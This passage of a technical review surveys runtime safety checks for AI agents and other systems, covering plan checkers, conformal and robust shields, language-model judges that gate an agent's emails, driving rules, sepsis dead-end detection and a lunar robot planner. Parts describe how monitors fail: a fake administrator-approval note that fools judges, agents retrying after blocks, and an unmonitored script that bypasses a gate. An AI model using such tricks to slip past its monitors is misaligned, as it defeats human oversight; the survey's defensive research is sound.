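Zhu and Wang combine a gate on actions with a check on plans. They can do this because they restrict both to a finite set of possibilities. A gate alone would stop the release assistant from routing traffic, but only after it had selected the unreviewed version. Their system is designed to catch the mistake in the plan, before the assistant acts on it.

The user first approves a task description that lists the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the accounts or files the agent may touch, and any duties such as a review. Before the agent adds, replaces or delegates a subgoal, it must state which sequences of actions could follow. The checker checks them all and accepts the change only if every sequence stays within the task. In the release example, the agent tries to drop the review and make "production responds" its new goal, and the checker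 refuses the change before any traffic moves. The gate checks each action again just before it takes effect.

#### The 96 cases

To test the system, Zhu and Wang wrote 48 pairs of cases. In each pair, one plan stays within the task and the other drifts outside it, for example by changing the order of actions or touching more accounts. They compared their full system with five simpler checks. All six let the 48 legitimate plans finish. The table shows what happened to the 48 drifting plans.

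| Check | Stopped in time | Detected afterwards | Not caught | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | 4 | 0 | 44 | 33 |
| Fixed list of actions and resources for each goal | 9 | 0 | 39 | 33 |
| Declared purpose of each action | 9 | 0 | 39 | 33 |
| Final state only | 4 | 33 | 11 | 33 |
| Full history and remaining plan | 37 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Zhu and Wang's system | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

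Adding history made the largest difference, as the proof about actions *a* and *b* suggests. An action's declared purpose was no substitute for history, because an action can serve that purpose and still come at the wrong time. The final-state check detected all 33 forbidden states, but only after the agent had reached them.

The history check missed 11 plans, none of which reached a forbidden state. Five used resources outside the task, five relied on an outdated approval, and one combined the results of several subtasks without the required evidence. Zhu and Wang hadn't given the history check the information needed to detect these violations. Their system's advantage in these 11 cases therefore comes from how they set up the comparison, and they don't present it as proof that their system is better than other monitors.

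Zhu and Wang constructed the cases to contain violations, so the 33 out of 48 is not an estimate of how often real agents fail either. Ignoring task and tool names, the 96 cases have only 25 distinct structures. The task structures in half of the pairs come from public benchmarks, but no language model chose any of the actions. The experiment shows that the checker applies its rules correctly to the plans it is given. It doesn't test whether a real agent could describe its plans in the required form, or how often it would need several attempts.

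The checks were fast, with a median of less than a tenth of a millisecond for a change of plan. But subtasks that run in parallel can quickly exceed the system's limits, because the checker has to consider every order in which their actions might occur. For subtasks with ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₘ actions, the number of orders can be as high as

$$\frac{(\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_m)!}{\ell_1!\,\ell_2!\cdots\ell_m!}$$

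Two five-action subtasks can be interleaved in 252 ways, just within the system's limit of 256 for a single goal. With six actions each, there are 924 ways, and the system blocks the plan because it can't finish the check.

Zhu and Wang's safety proof assumes that every action that matters passes through the gate, that the gate's model includes all the effects of each action, and that the action carried out is the one the gate approved. An assistant with a second route to the production server, such as a script that the gate doesn't monitor, could deploy unreviewed code without the gate refusing any action.

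## When the check misreads the state, the model or the action

A check can apply its rule correctly and still approve a dangerous action because its information is wrong. A camera may place a drone in the wrong cell, an engineer may have estimated the wind from too few flights, or a program that screens emails may miss a customer's address. The guarantees for safe states, thresholds and budgets assume that the check's information is correct.

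### Reading the state from a camera image

Scarbro and colleagues study an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from each image. If the aircraft is at the left edge but the network places it on the centre line, a shield that relies on that estimate may allow another turn to the left.

A *conformal shield* uses a network that returns a set of possible states instead of a single one. The shield allows an action only if an ordinary shield would allow it in every state in the set. If the set includes both the centre line and the left edge as possible positions for the plane, the shield forbids a left turn.

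*Conformal prediction* determines how large the sets have to be. The network gives each state a probability. The engineer takes images that the network did not train on and looks up the probability it gave to the true state in each one. Suppose this was at least 4% for 95% of the images. If the set includes every state to which the network gives at least 4%, it will contain the true state for about 95% of new images. (The exact method adds a small correction for the number of images.) This percentage is the *coverage*. A poor network can reach the same coverage, but with larger sets. The new images must come from the same distribution as the old ones.

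#### The taxiing study

The study divides the plane's distance from the centre line into five ranges and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. At each step the plane moves forward, either left, right or straight, with a small chance of not doing what the controller chose. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The 5,500 images came from a simulator, where a small wheeled robot stood in for the plane.

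Scarbro and colleagues tried coverages of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, and risk limits of 10%, 20% and 30% with a look-ahead of five steps. For runs of up to 30 steps, they computed the probability that the plane fails, gets stuck or completes the run. The baseline was a shield that treats the network's single best estimate as correct.

Higher coverage made failure less likely, but it also made the sets larger, and a large set may have no action that is allowed in all of its states. The baseline never got stuck because each state on its own had at least one allowed action. At 95% coverage, the plane seldom got stuck and completed the run more often than with the baseline. At higher coverage, it was very likely to get stuck and completed the run less often. A stricter risk limit also made the plane get stuck more often. At 95% coverage, this increase was slight, and the stricter limit also reduced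 failures.

Part of the reduction in failures comes from how the study counts them. Getting stuck ends the run, so a stuck plane can't fail later. In the air, where a plane can't stop, the same failure rate would be much less reassuring.

#### Why coverage does not bound the whole run

A coverage of 95% applies to a single image. Over 30 images, the set will miss the true state 1.5 times on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 79%. Even if the coverage held in every state and after every history, a risk limit of 10% per step would guarantee only that the probability of failure within 30 steps is at most 1 − (0.95 × 0.9)³⁰, or about 99%.

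The coverage is also an average, and it changes with the mix of states. Suppose it is 99% near the centre line and 59% at the edges, where a mistake matters most. If 10% of the calibration images come from the edges, the average is 95%. For a plane that spends half its time at the edges, the average falls to 79%.

Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration images don't come from shielded runs. They suggest running the shielded plane, recalibrating with the new images, and repeating. But each recalibration changes the sets, which changes the allowed actions and therefore the next images. They leave open whether this procedure would yield a guarantee for a single step, let alone for a whole run.

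The computed probabilities avoid some of these problems because they describe whole runs. But the computation draws a new set at each step, based only on how often the network returned each set for that state. If glare from wet tarmac confuses the camera for ten images in a row, the computation treats this as ten unrelated errors. Ten wrong turns in a row are much more dangerous than ten scattered ones, so the real risk could be higher than the computed risk.

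### Estimating the model from data

Suppose a drone has crossed a cell 100 times without crashing. The observed crash rate is zero, so a shield that uses that rate will allow the crossing under any risk limit. But if the true risk were 3% per crossing, the drone would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 crossings without a crash.

The alternative is to give each probability a range that contains the true value with high confidence, and to assume the worst value in that range. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, in their work on robust shielding, treat this as a game in which an imaginary opponent picks the probabilities. The budgets the agent assigns to its possible next states must now average no more than its current budget, even under the opponent's worst choice. The proof that the budget limits the risk of the whole run then holds for any probabilities within the ranges.

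The resulting guarantee contains two probabilities. For example, an engineer may be 95% confident that the ranges are right, and if they are, at most 1% of runs end in harm. The 5% chance that a range is wrong doesn't average out over many flights, because the same error applies to every drone that uses the shield.

The ranges can be wide. By the union bound, the engineer can be 95% confident in 1,000 ranges at once if each has at most a 0.005% chance of being wrong. The table shows the highest crash risk still possible when no crossing has ended in a crash, calculated with two common statistical methods.

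| Crossings without a crash | Clopper–Pearson interval | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.05% | 1.6% |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is much tighter for rare harms. Neither method can show that a crash is impossible, however many crossings succeed. To rule one out, the engineer has to supply a list of possible outcomes or assume a minimum probability for every possible outcome.

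The experiments covered two versions of each of three simulated environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built on observed frequencies earned high rewards but often missed the required level of safety when samples were few or moderate. Shields built on ranges met the requirement but earned lower rewards until more data was available. In a slippery version of Pac-Man with too few samples, the ranges were so wide that no shield could be built. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm that the risk was small, so the proof supports these shields more strongly than the experiments do.

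#### Learning from a fixed dataset

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) presents a shield for an agent that can't experiment and has only records of past behaviour. The shield uses Hoeffding's inequality and an absolute threshold to ensure, with a confidence of 90% in the paper's experiments, that every action it allows has a best-case risk within the limit. As with any absolute threshold, the risks still add up over a plan.

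The shield helped most when data were scarce. The largest of the four test problems was a maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states. In that maze, the worst 1% of results with the shield were better on average than the typical result without it. On a simulated frozen lake, agents with little data learned to avoid the holes but never reached the goal.

#### Caution that prevents learning

Brorholt and colleagues update the shield while the agent learns. Suppose the limit is 20% and the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30%. A *robust* shield uses the 30% estimate and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the 10% estimate and allows it. If the agent never takes the action, the range never narrows and the robust shield blocks it forever, even if the true risk is 10%.

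They therefore let the agent ignore the shield and choose any action at random on 5% of training steps. This produces the missing data but leaves the agent unprotected on those steps.

Robust estimates didn't always lead to safer behaviour. In a simulation of aircraft collision avoidance, the agent first found a mediocre route and used it often, which narrowed the ranges along it. The shield then kept the agent on this route because the alternatives were less certain, although one of them might have been safer. The limit was 5%, but about 8% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe. Much of the time, no action passed the threshold, so the shield mostly fell back on allowing the least risky actions.

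### Judging what an action means

Some rules depend on what an action means. Ray's assistant, which already has a cap on transfers, must also never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A counter can't detect personal information, so the gate needs a *judge*, typically a language model, to score each proposed email. The gate blocks emails with high scores. The judge's errors are either *misses*, which let violations through, or *false blocks*, which stop emails that comply with the rule.

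Consider a judge with three possible scores.

| Score | Share of violations | Share of compliant emails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 80% |
| Medium | 25% | 15% |
| High | 70% | 5% |

If the gate blocks only high-scoring emails, it misses 30% of violations and blocks 5% of compliant emails. If it also blocks medium-scoring emails, it misses 5% of violations and blocks 20% of compliant emails. To reduce the misses to 1%, it would have to block four out of five low-scoring emails at random as well, which would raise the false blocks to 84%.

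Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that no rule based on the same information can improve on this trade-off. The best rule first blocks emails with the scores that are most common among violations relative to compliant emails. Combining several judges helps only if they add information, such as who the recipient is.

Misses also accumulate over the steps of a plan. If an agent proposes a violation at each of 20 steps and the gate independently misses 5% of them, at least one gets through in 64% of runs. By the union bound, a miss rate of 0.25% or less keeps that chance to at most 5%. To reach that rate, the gate in the example would have to block 96% of compliant emails.

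#### Choosing the threshold from examples

Ray chooses the threshold by a form of conformal calibration on known violations. In one test, 23 judges scored 97 ordinary instructions and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that encounter malicious instructions. With a target miss rate of 5%, every judge's calibrated threshold blocked everything.

The small number of examples explains this result. The method guards against bad luck by counting one extra, imaginary miss, so with *n* example violations it can't certify a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1). Ray calibrated on half of the attack goals at a time, which gave at most 18 examples. The lowest rate the method could certify was therefore 5.3%, and even a perfect judge would have failed. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of attack goals but blocked 78% of ordinary instructions.

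Certifying a miss rate of 0.25% takes at least 399 violations. Ray also shows that the engineer can calibrate on whole episodes and count an episode as a failure if any violation gets through. Limiting the chance of failure in an episode to 5% then takes at least 19 episodes, however long they are, but they must be representative of future ones.

An attacker can cause a check to misread what it is judging. Ray added a 16-token note claiming administrator approval to the text the judges read. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested this way.

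#### What the agent does after a block

Scoring the actions in old logs gives an incomplete estimate of a gate's performance, because the logs don't contain what the agent would propose instead when the gate blocks an action.

Ray proves that this gap can matter, using two systems that each make two proposals. The judge gives every proposal the same score. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is harmless in both systems. If the gate blocks the first proposal, one system continues harmlessly, but the other may try a new violation. Without a gate, the two systems produce the same logs and scores.

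To rule out all harm, the gate has to block the first proposal in both systems. It can then allow the second proposal from the system that gives up, but it has to block the one from the system that tries again. If 10% of first proposals and 10% of retries are violations, the gate blocks an average of 0.9 harmless proposals per run in the system that gives up and 1.8 in the system that tries again. The engineer can't tell which system they have from unblocked runs, however many they collect.

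A miss rate is an average over a particular stream of proposed actions, and the gate changes that stream, for example when an agent tries again after a block. Shields with a guarantee for every policy don't have this problem, because the guarantee already covers an agent that retries.

Ray therefore reran an agent with the gate switched on. The table shows the results for 949 episodes in each condition, with judges of 7 billion and 3 billion parameters.

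| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. The reduction with the lighter gate was not statistically significant.

A separate comparison used the same 389 tasks with and without each gate. With the lighter gate, 29 attacks succeeded only when it was off and 22 succeeded only when it was on. With the stricter gate, the figures were 34 and 5. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate on as evidence that blocking led the agent to take a different series of actions.

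### How one mistake leads to others

Researchers in *imitation learning*, where an agent learns to copy an expert, have long studied errors that change the situations an agent meets later. Suppose an agent learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver. If it drifts towards the verge, it sees views that aren't in the recordings, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that the resulting bound on the agent's extra cost grows with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the agent makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, and each bad step costs 1. The first mistake comes at step *t* with probability at most ε, and in the worst case it spoils all the remaining steps. Over *T* steps, the expected extra cost is at most

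$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(T+(T-1)+\dots+1\bigr)\ =\ \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, this is about 5 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if the agent always recovered at once. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a model with only three states can produce this quadratic growth.

The square appears because the loss continues at every step after the mistake. A crash that ends the run counts only once, so mistakes can raise the probability of a crash by at most ε*T*.

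The same reasoning bounds the chance that a perception network will leave the true state out of its set of possible states at least once during a run. An engineer could simulate shielded runs, adding the true state to the set whenever the network misses it, and measure the fraction of steps with a miss. A real run behaves like these simulated runs until the first miss, so the chance of any miss in *T* steps is at most *T* times the measured rate, however badly the network performs after a miss. For a 30-step run, a miss rate of 0.1% per step would give a bound of 3%.

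#### Learning from the agent's own mistakes

The standard remedy in imitation learning is *DAgger* (short for "data aggregation"). As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes, the engineer runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the correct action in the states the policy reached, adds these answers to the training data and trains again. The repeated recalibration that Scarbro and colleagues propose follows the same pattern.

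DAgger works well when mistakes are easy to repair. If a single mistake adds at most μ to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the bound grows in proportion to μ*T* instead of *T*². If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, μ may be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that asking the expert can't improve the worst case.

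#### When the growth is not quadratic

Foster and colleagues show that an agent can sometimes avoid quadratic growth without asking the expert anything. Their analysis considers the chance that the agent departs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of scaling up a per-step error rate. A recorded run is evidence against every candidate policy that would have departed from the expert during it. With enough recordings, the remaining candidates rarely depart from the expert at all, even in long runs, so the expected extra cost grows in proportion to *T*. Ray's calibration on whole episodes avoids a factor of *T* in a similar way.

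The result holds only if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, some candidate policy matches the expert exactly, and the learned policy uses the same parameters at every step. Quadratic growth can return if the agent learns a separate rule for each step or if the expert acts at random. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the agent's shortfall as a fraction of the total available reward did not grow with the length of the run.

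Real agents often can't match the expert exactly. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that this mismatch, more than a shortage of data, makes errors grow with the length of the task. DAgger performed best in all of the paper's tasks. For robots with continuous movements, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that large errors at a few steps, which a low average error rate can hide, can make the motion unstable no matter how closely the policy matches the expert on the expert's own path.

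## Action-level rules in driving, medicine and space robotics

A car in the middle lane of a motorway can't stop its neighbours from steering into it, so a check that demanded safety against everything they might do would rule out driving there at all. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a weaker requirement, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). Its rules are meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a collision, provided other road users stay within stated limits.

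The driving rules were meant to be provable because test drives can't practically show that a car is safe enough. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer than that would take around a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

### The following distance

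The simplest rule applies to a car that follows another in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the follower accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes only moderately. The follower needs a gap of at least

$$d_{\min}\ =\ \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

where *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, *a* is the follower's highest acceleration, *b*ᵣ is the braking it promises to achieve and *b*_f is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

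Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 1 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 20 + 1 = 21 m before braking, reaching 22 m/s, and another 60.5 m while braking. The front car stops after 25 m, so the required gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. With a reaction time of 0.3 s, the gap would be about 34 m.

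When the gap falls below *d*ₘᵢₙ, the follower must make a *proper response*. During the reaction time it may do anything except accelerate at more than 2 m/s². After that it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must not set off.

The proof is by induction over periods of danger rather than single steps. The gap is safe when the follower sets off, and a collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe. At that moment the gap is still just large enough for the proper response, so the follower either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision. The same argument covers each later period of danger. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the rule for cars in a single lane with a computer-checked proof.

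*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) compares the safe gap to the precondition of a program. The car can check this condition from current speeds and positions. If it holds, the proper response is safe to carry out. Hasuo uses "contracts" to mean the limits on behaviour that every road user must respect and may rely on others to respect.

When many cars are nearby, the follower checks each one separately and obeys the strictest limit. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The response then depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car brakes if it has come too close from behind, and stops drifting if it is moving into its neighbour's lane.

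These limits don't conflict, unlike the earlier barrier functions for a wall ahead and a truck close behind, because RSS makes the truck responsible for the gap behind the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a duty to speed up when another vehicle approaches from behind would recreate the conflict, because the car in front might be braking at the same time.

They prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow the full set of rules, which also covers junctions, pedestrians and blocked views.

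### What the driving rules assume

#### Other drivers

Suppose the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once. If a car following 56.5 m behind brakes at only the 4 m/s² that the rule requires, it needs 81.5 m to stop and hits the wreck at about 14 m/s.

RSS also requires a car to brake harder or swerve if that would avoid a crash without causing another. Such a manoeuvre may not exist, so RSS can only make a claim about who is responsible for a crash. Hasuo argues that whoever broke the rules is liable, which would clearly limit manufacturers' liability. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) finds that delays complicate this claim, because two cars may place the start of the danger at different times.

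Aircraft engineers have tried a more gradual fallback. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues build a collision-avoidance controller that intervenes at the last moment at which a provably safe manoeuvre is still available. If no manoeuvre meets the conditions of the proof, the controller compares the options by how close each comes to meeting those conditions.

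#### Hidden road users

Under RSS, a car must allow for road users it can't see, but it can assume they are moving at a reasonable speed. If it had to allow for a hidden car at any speed, it could never pull out of a junction where a building blocks its view. The maximum speed it must assume depends on the road and on who has priority.

On a motorway, the car ahead may swerve at the last moment to avoid a stationary car that the follower couldn't see. A follower travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, and drivers often keep a smaller gap than that. RSS lets the follower assume that the car ahead was itself keeping a safe distance. If it wasn't, the follower may obey every rule and still hit the stationary car, while the car that broke the rules avoids the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is unclear in this case.

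The rules also can't protect against a car that the sensors don't detect, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out.

#### Brakes and roads

A driver can't see how hard the car ahead is able to brake. To rule out every rear-end collision, the driver would have to assume that each car ahead brakes as well as the best-braking vehicle in the world, such as a race car. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives this as the reason for relying on reasonable assumptions instead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values for these assumptions.

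The follower's own braking is uncertain too. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list worn or overheated brakes, slopes, and curves that use up the tyres' grip. They also warn that a change in the surroundings can endanger cars that have followed every rule. If a wet road halves both cars' braking, the required gap in the example rises from 56.5 m to 92 m, so a car that moves from dry road to wet at the old gap is about 35 m too close.

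Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula doesn't handle. If the follower has the better brakes, 8 m/s² against 4 m/s², and everything else stays the same, the formula requires a gap of only 1.25 m, because the follower would come to rest behind the front car's final position. But the gap shrinks by 7.5 m before the two speeds match, so the cars collide before they stop. The original proof remains valid because it covers only cases where the follower brakes less hard than the front car, but a car with good brakes behind a heavy lorry needs Koopman and colleagues' extended formula.

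They propose handling variable conditions by dividing them into small domains, such as dry level road or icy hill, and proving the rule separately for each. The only uncertainty left is whether the car has recognised the right domain.

#### Standards and tests

Hasuo reports that people who write standards for automated driving often advocate RSS, notably in developing IEEE 2846. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS as an additional check. It generates dangerous traffic situations and replays them with a reference driver in place of the tested car. The main reference driver follows UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and brakes gradually as the risk rises.

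*ScenePilot* (2026) treats the caution in the RSS distances as an advantage on the road but a drawback when searching for difficult test cases, so it replaces those distances with ones based on physical limits. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Delay increases the distance RSS requires, and an extra half second of reaction time would raise the 56.5 m gap to 73 m.

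### When one car's guarantee rests on another's

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) study a column of ten cars. The front car drives freely, and each of the other nine has its own shield. Once a second, each of these nine chooses to brake, hold its speed or accelerate, observing only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above zero and below 200 m.

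The obvious design, in which each car has a shield that keeps a safe gap to the car ahead, is impossible for most of the cars because the car behind might crash into them. In this model, a crash disables both cars, and a disabled car can't avoid hitting the car ahead. Seeing the gap behind wouldn't help, because a car can't make the one behind it brake.

The solution is to let each car assume that the car behind won't hit it, which that car's shield guarantees. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no assumption. The car ahead of it relies on that shield, the next car relies on both, and so on to the front.

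The order matters because circular guarantees don't rule out a crash. If car A is guaranteed to stay safe only as long as car B does, and vice versa, both guarantees hold even when the two cars crash. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each shield rely only on the guarantees of shields earlier in the order. They prove that the shields together then keep the whole column safe, provided the shields always leave at least one joint action available. The cars don't need to communicate while driving.

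Separate shields are also much faster to compute. For three cars and a maximum gap of 50 m, a single shield for the whole column took 78 minutes, while the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 m, the researchers stopped the joint computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. One car's shield for that range took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for all nine cars. Someone still has to find suitable promises, and the paper offers no automatic method for doing so.

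### Treatments that lead to a dead end

Doctors in intensive care also make a series of decisions, but nobody has a formula for how a patient will respond. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, use hospital records to identify treatments to avoid, which takes less data than finding the best treatment. They define a *medical dead end* as a condition in which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, so a patient with a 90% risk of death is not in one. This definition is stricter than the one in the drone example, where a state was a dead end if no policy could guarantee safety.

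#### The cap on each treatment

Let σ(*s*, *a*) be the best-case risk of treatment *a* for a patient in state *s*, meaning the probability of death if all later care is as good as possible. The method caps the probability π(*a* | *s*) of choosing the treatment:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \le\ 1-\sigma(s,a)$$

If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death, σ is at least 80%, so a policy that obeys the cap chooses it at most 20% of the time. If the treatment is certain to lead there, the policy never chooses it.

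The theorem applies to each treatment separately, so it guarantees little about the plan as a whole. Suppose a doctor has 25 options, of which one is harmless and each of the other 24 has, even in the best case, a 95% risk of killing the patient. A policy that never picks the harmless option and picks each dangerous one 1/24 of the time (about 4.2%) stays within every cap but still has a 95% risk of killing the patient.

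In a dead end, by contrast, the rule caps the probability of every treatment at zero, so no policy can satisfy it. A doctor still has to act in this stuck state. Fatemi and colleagues use their estimates to warn clinicians, not to choose or block treatments automatically.

#### The intensive-care records

The study used records from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital patients, for 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. The study divided treatment into 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network summarised each patient's history in four-hour steps. A second network estimated the lowest achievable risk of death after each treatment, and a third estimated the highest achievable chance of recovery.

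The thresholds for a red flag were a 25% risk of death and a 75% chance of recovery. Fatemi and colleagues flagged a patient's overall condition using the median estimate over all 25 treatments, because the estimate for the best treatment might be an extreme error. A red flag therefore does not show that nothing could save the patient.

The flags were more common among patients who died than among survivors. A day before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Among patients who died, 32.6% kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. In the test set of 2,942 patients, these rates correspond to about 92 patients who died and 13 survivors, who can't have been in a dead end because they lived.

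Fatemi and colleagues also compared 77 survivors and 74 patients who died, lining up their records at the first flag. The two groups' estimates were similar before the flag and diverged after it. They began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, when the treatments given scored clearly worse than the best five of the 25. This suggests that better options were available.

#### What past records cannot prove

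The scores of those better options are estimates too. Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, so a harmless drug can look deadly. Suppose 100 patients are severely ill and 900 mildly ill, and their risks of death are 50% and 5% with or without a drug. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. About 26% of the treated patients die, compared with 6% of the untreated. If the state records severity, the difference disappears. But a doctor may react to signs that the database doesn't contain.

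Calling a state a dead end is also a claim about every possible treatment, including those that no doctor tried on a similar patient. The networks have to extrapolate to these cases, and the records can't show whether they do so correctly. The outcome is ambiguous too, because the study counts the last record of a patient who died as the point of death, even when the patient asked for treatment to stop. A death after that decision is not evidence that further treatment would have failed.

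Fatemi and colleagues didn't test the method at another hospital, ask clinicians to judge its warnings, or examine how it performs for different demographic groups. They warn against using it as the only basis for denying a patient treatment. Doing so could also corrupt later data, because the outcomes of patients whose doctors gave up on them would appear to confirm the method's warnings.

### Irreversible actions on the Moon

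A robot that repairs equipment can often try something and see whether it works, which a doctor can't safely do. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety check based on this ability to try things out. The paper's robot maintains an uncrewed outpost near the Moon's south pole and gets its plans from a language model, which may be wrong about anything.

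In one mission, a power unit has failed because of a faulty module, and the spare listed in the inventory is unusable. Other units that are switched on contain working modules, but removing one would permanently damage its connector, so the robot needs approval from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon sink below the horizon.

#### Two standards of evidence

The system, called AKR (for "asymmetric knowledge-level replanning"), marks each relevant fact as true, false or undecided. The robot may take a reversible action unless one of its preconditions is known to be false. It may take an irreversible action only if all its preconditions are known to be true. So it can reach for a spare that might not be there, losing a few seconds if it isn't, but it can't remove a module from a live unit while any precondition is undecided. Approval from Earth is a precondition that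 the robot can settle only by radio request.

If the model proposes an irreversible action with undecided preconditions, AKR looks for the quickest set of measurements that would settle them in time. Reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds, while a request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds. If Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission, the robot must send the request within the first 616.5 seconds. If too little time is left for the measurements, AKR stops and reports which action it can no longer approve. For reversible actions, the robot may rely on each unverified fact only once. If that attempt fails, it has to check the fact by measurement.

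The main theorem is that the robot never takes an irreversible action on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The proof is again by induction. AKR starts with surveyed facts that are true and updates them only from measurements, never from the inventory or the model's output. If a measurement after an action is inconclusive, AKR marks the affected fact as undecided, even if it was previously known. The facts marked as true are therefore always true. ToolGate's similar proof covered only its own record of facts, whereas AKR's record must also match the world.

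That match is assumed, and it holds only if conclusive measurements are correct, actions change only what the robot's model lists, and nothing changes between the last reading and the action.

#### The tests

Huang and colleagues compared AKR in simulation with two older rules, one strict and one lenient about every action. The figures for hazardous actions come from 21,000 simplified trials per rule with correct sensors, and the times come from 27 detailed runs per rule with the language model as planner.

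| Rule | Reversible actions | Irreversible actions | Trials with a hazardous action | Median time relative to the fastest successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (K-replanner) | Known to be safe | Known to be safe | 0 | 1.50 |
| Lenient (FF-Replan) | Not known to be unsafe | Not known to be unsafe | About 7% | 1.13 |
| AKR | Not known to be unsafe | Known to be safe | 0 | 1.10 |

The theorem predicts the zero for AKR because these trials met its assumptions, so the result mainly shows that the software works as designed. The detailed runs are a harder test. In 58 runs with AKR, the language model proposed 19 irreversible actions with an undecided precondition, and the researchers inserted four more. AKR withheld all 23. In 36 runs under the lenient rule, the robot carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. With only 58 runs, the absence of hazards under AKR is still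 consistent with a hazard rate of up to about 5%.

The strict rule was as safe as AKR but could leave the robot stuck holding an item it couldn't identify. To identify an item in its gripper, the robot has to put it down, read its plate and pick it up again. The strict rule allows this only on a support the robot knows is free, but the robot needs an empty gripper to read a support's plate and check. AKR lets the robot try a support that may be occupied, because a failed attempt only wastes time.

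AKR also completed 20 of 21 runs with unforeseen faults or obstacles that no written procedure covered, while two conventional systems that relied on procedures written in advance completed none of the same missions. After engineers revised the procedures for six of these missions, one system completed four of them and the other completed all six. AKR was much slower on routine deliveries, with a median of 1,201 seconds against about 470 for the other two. These times exclude the language model's thinking time, which had a median of 744 seconds per run in the harder missions.

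#### Sensor errors and dropped items

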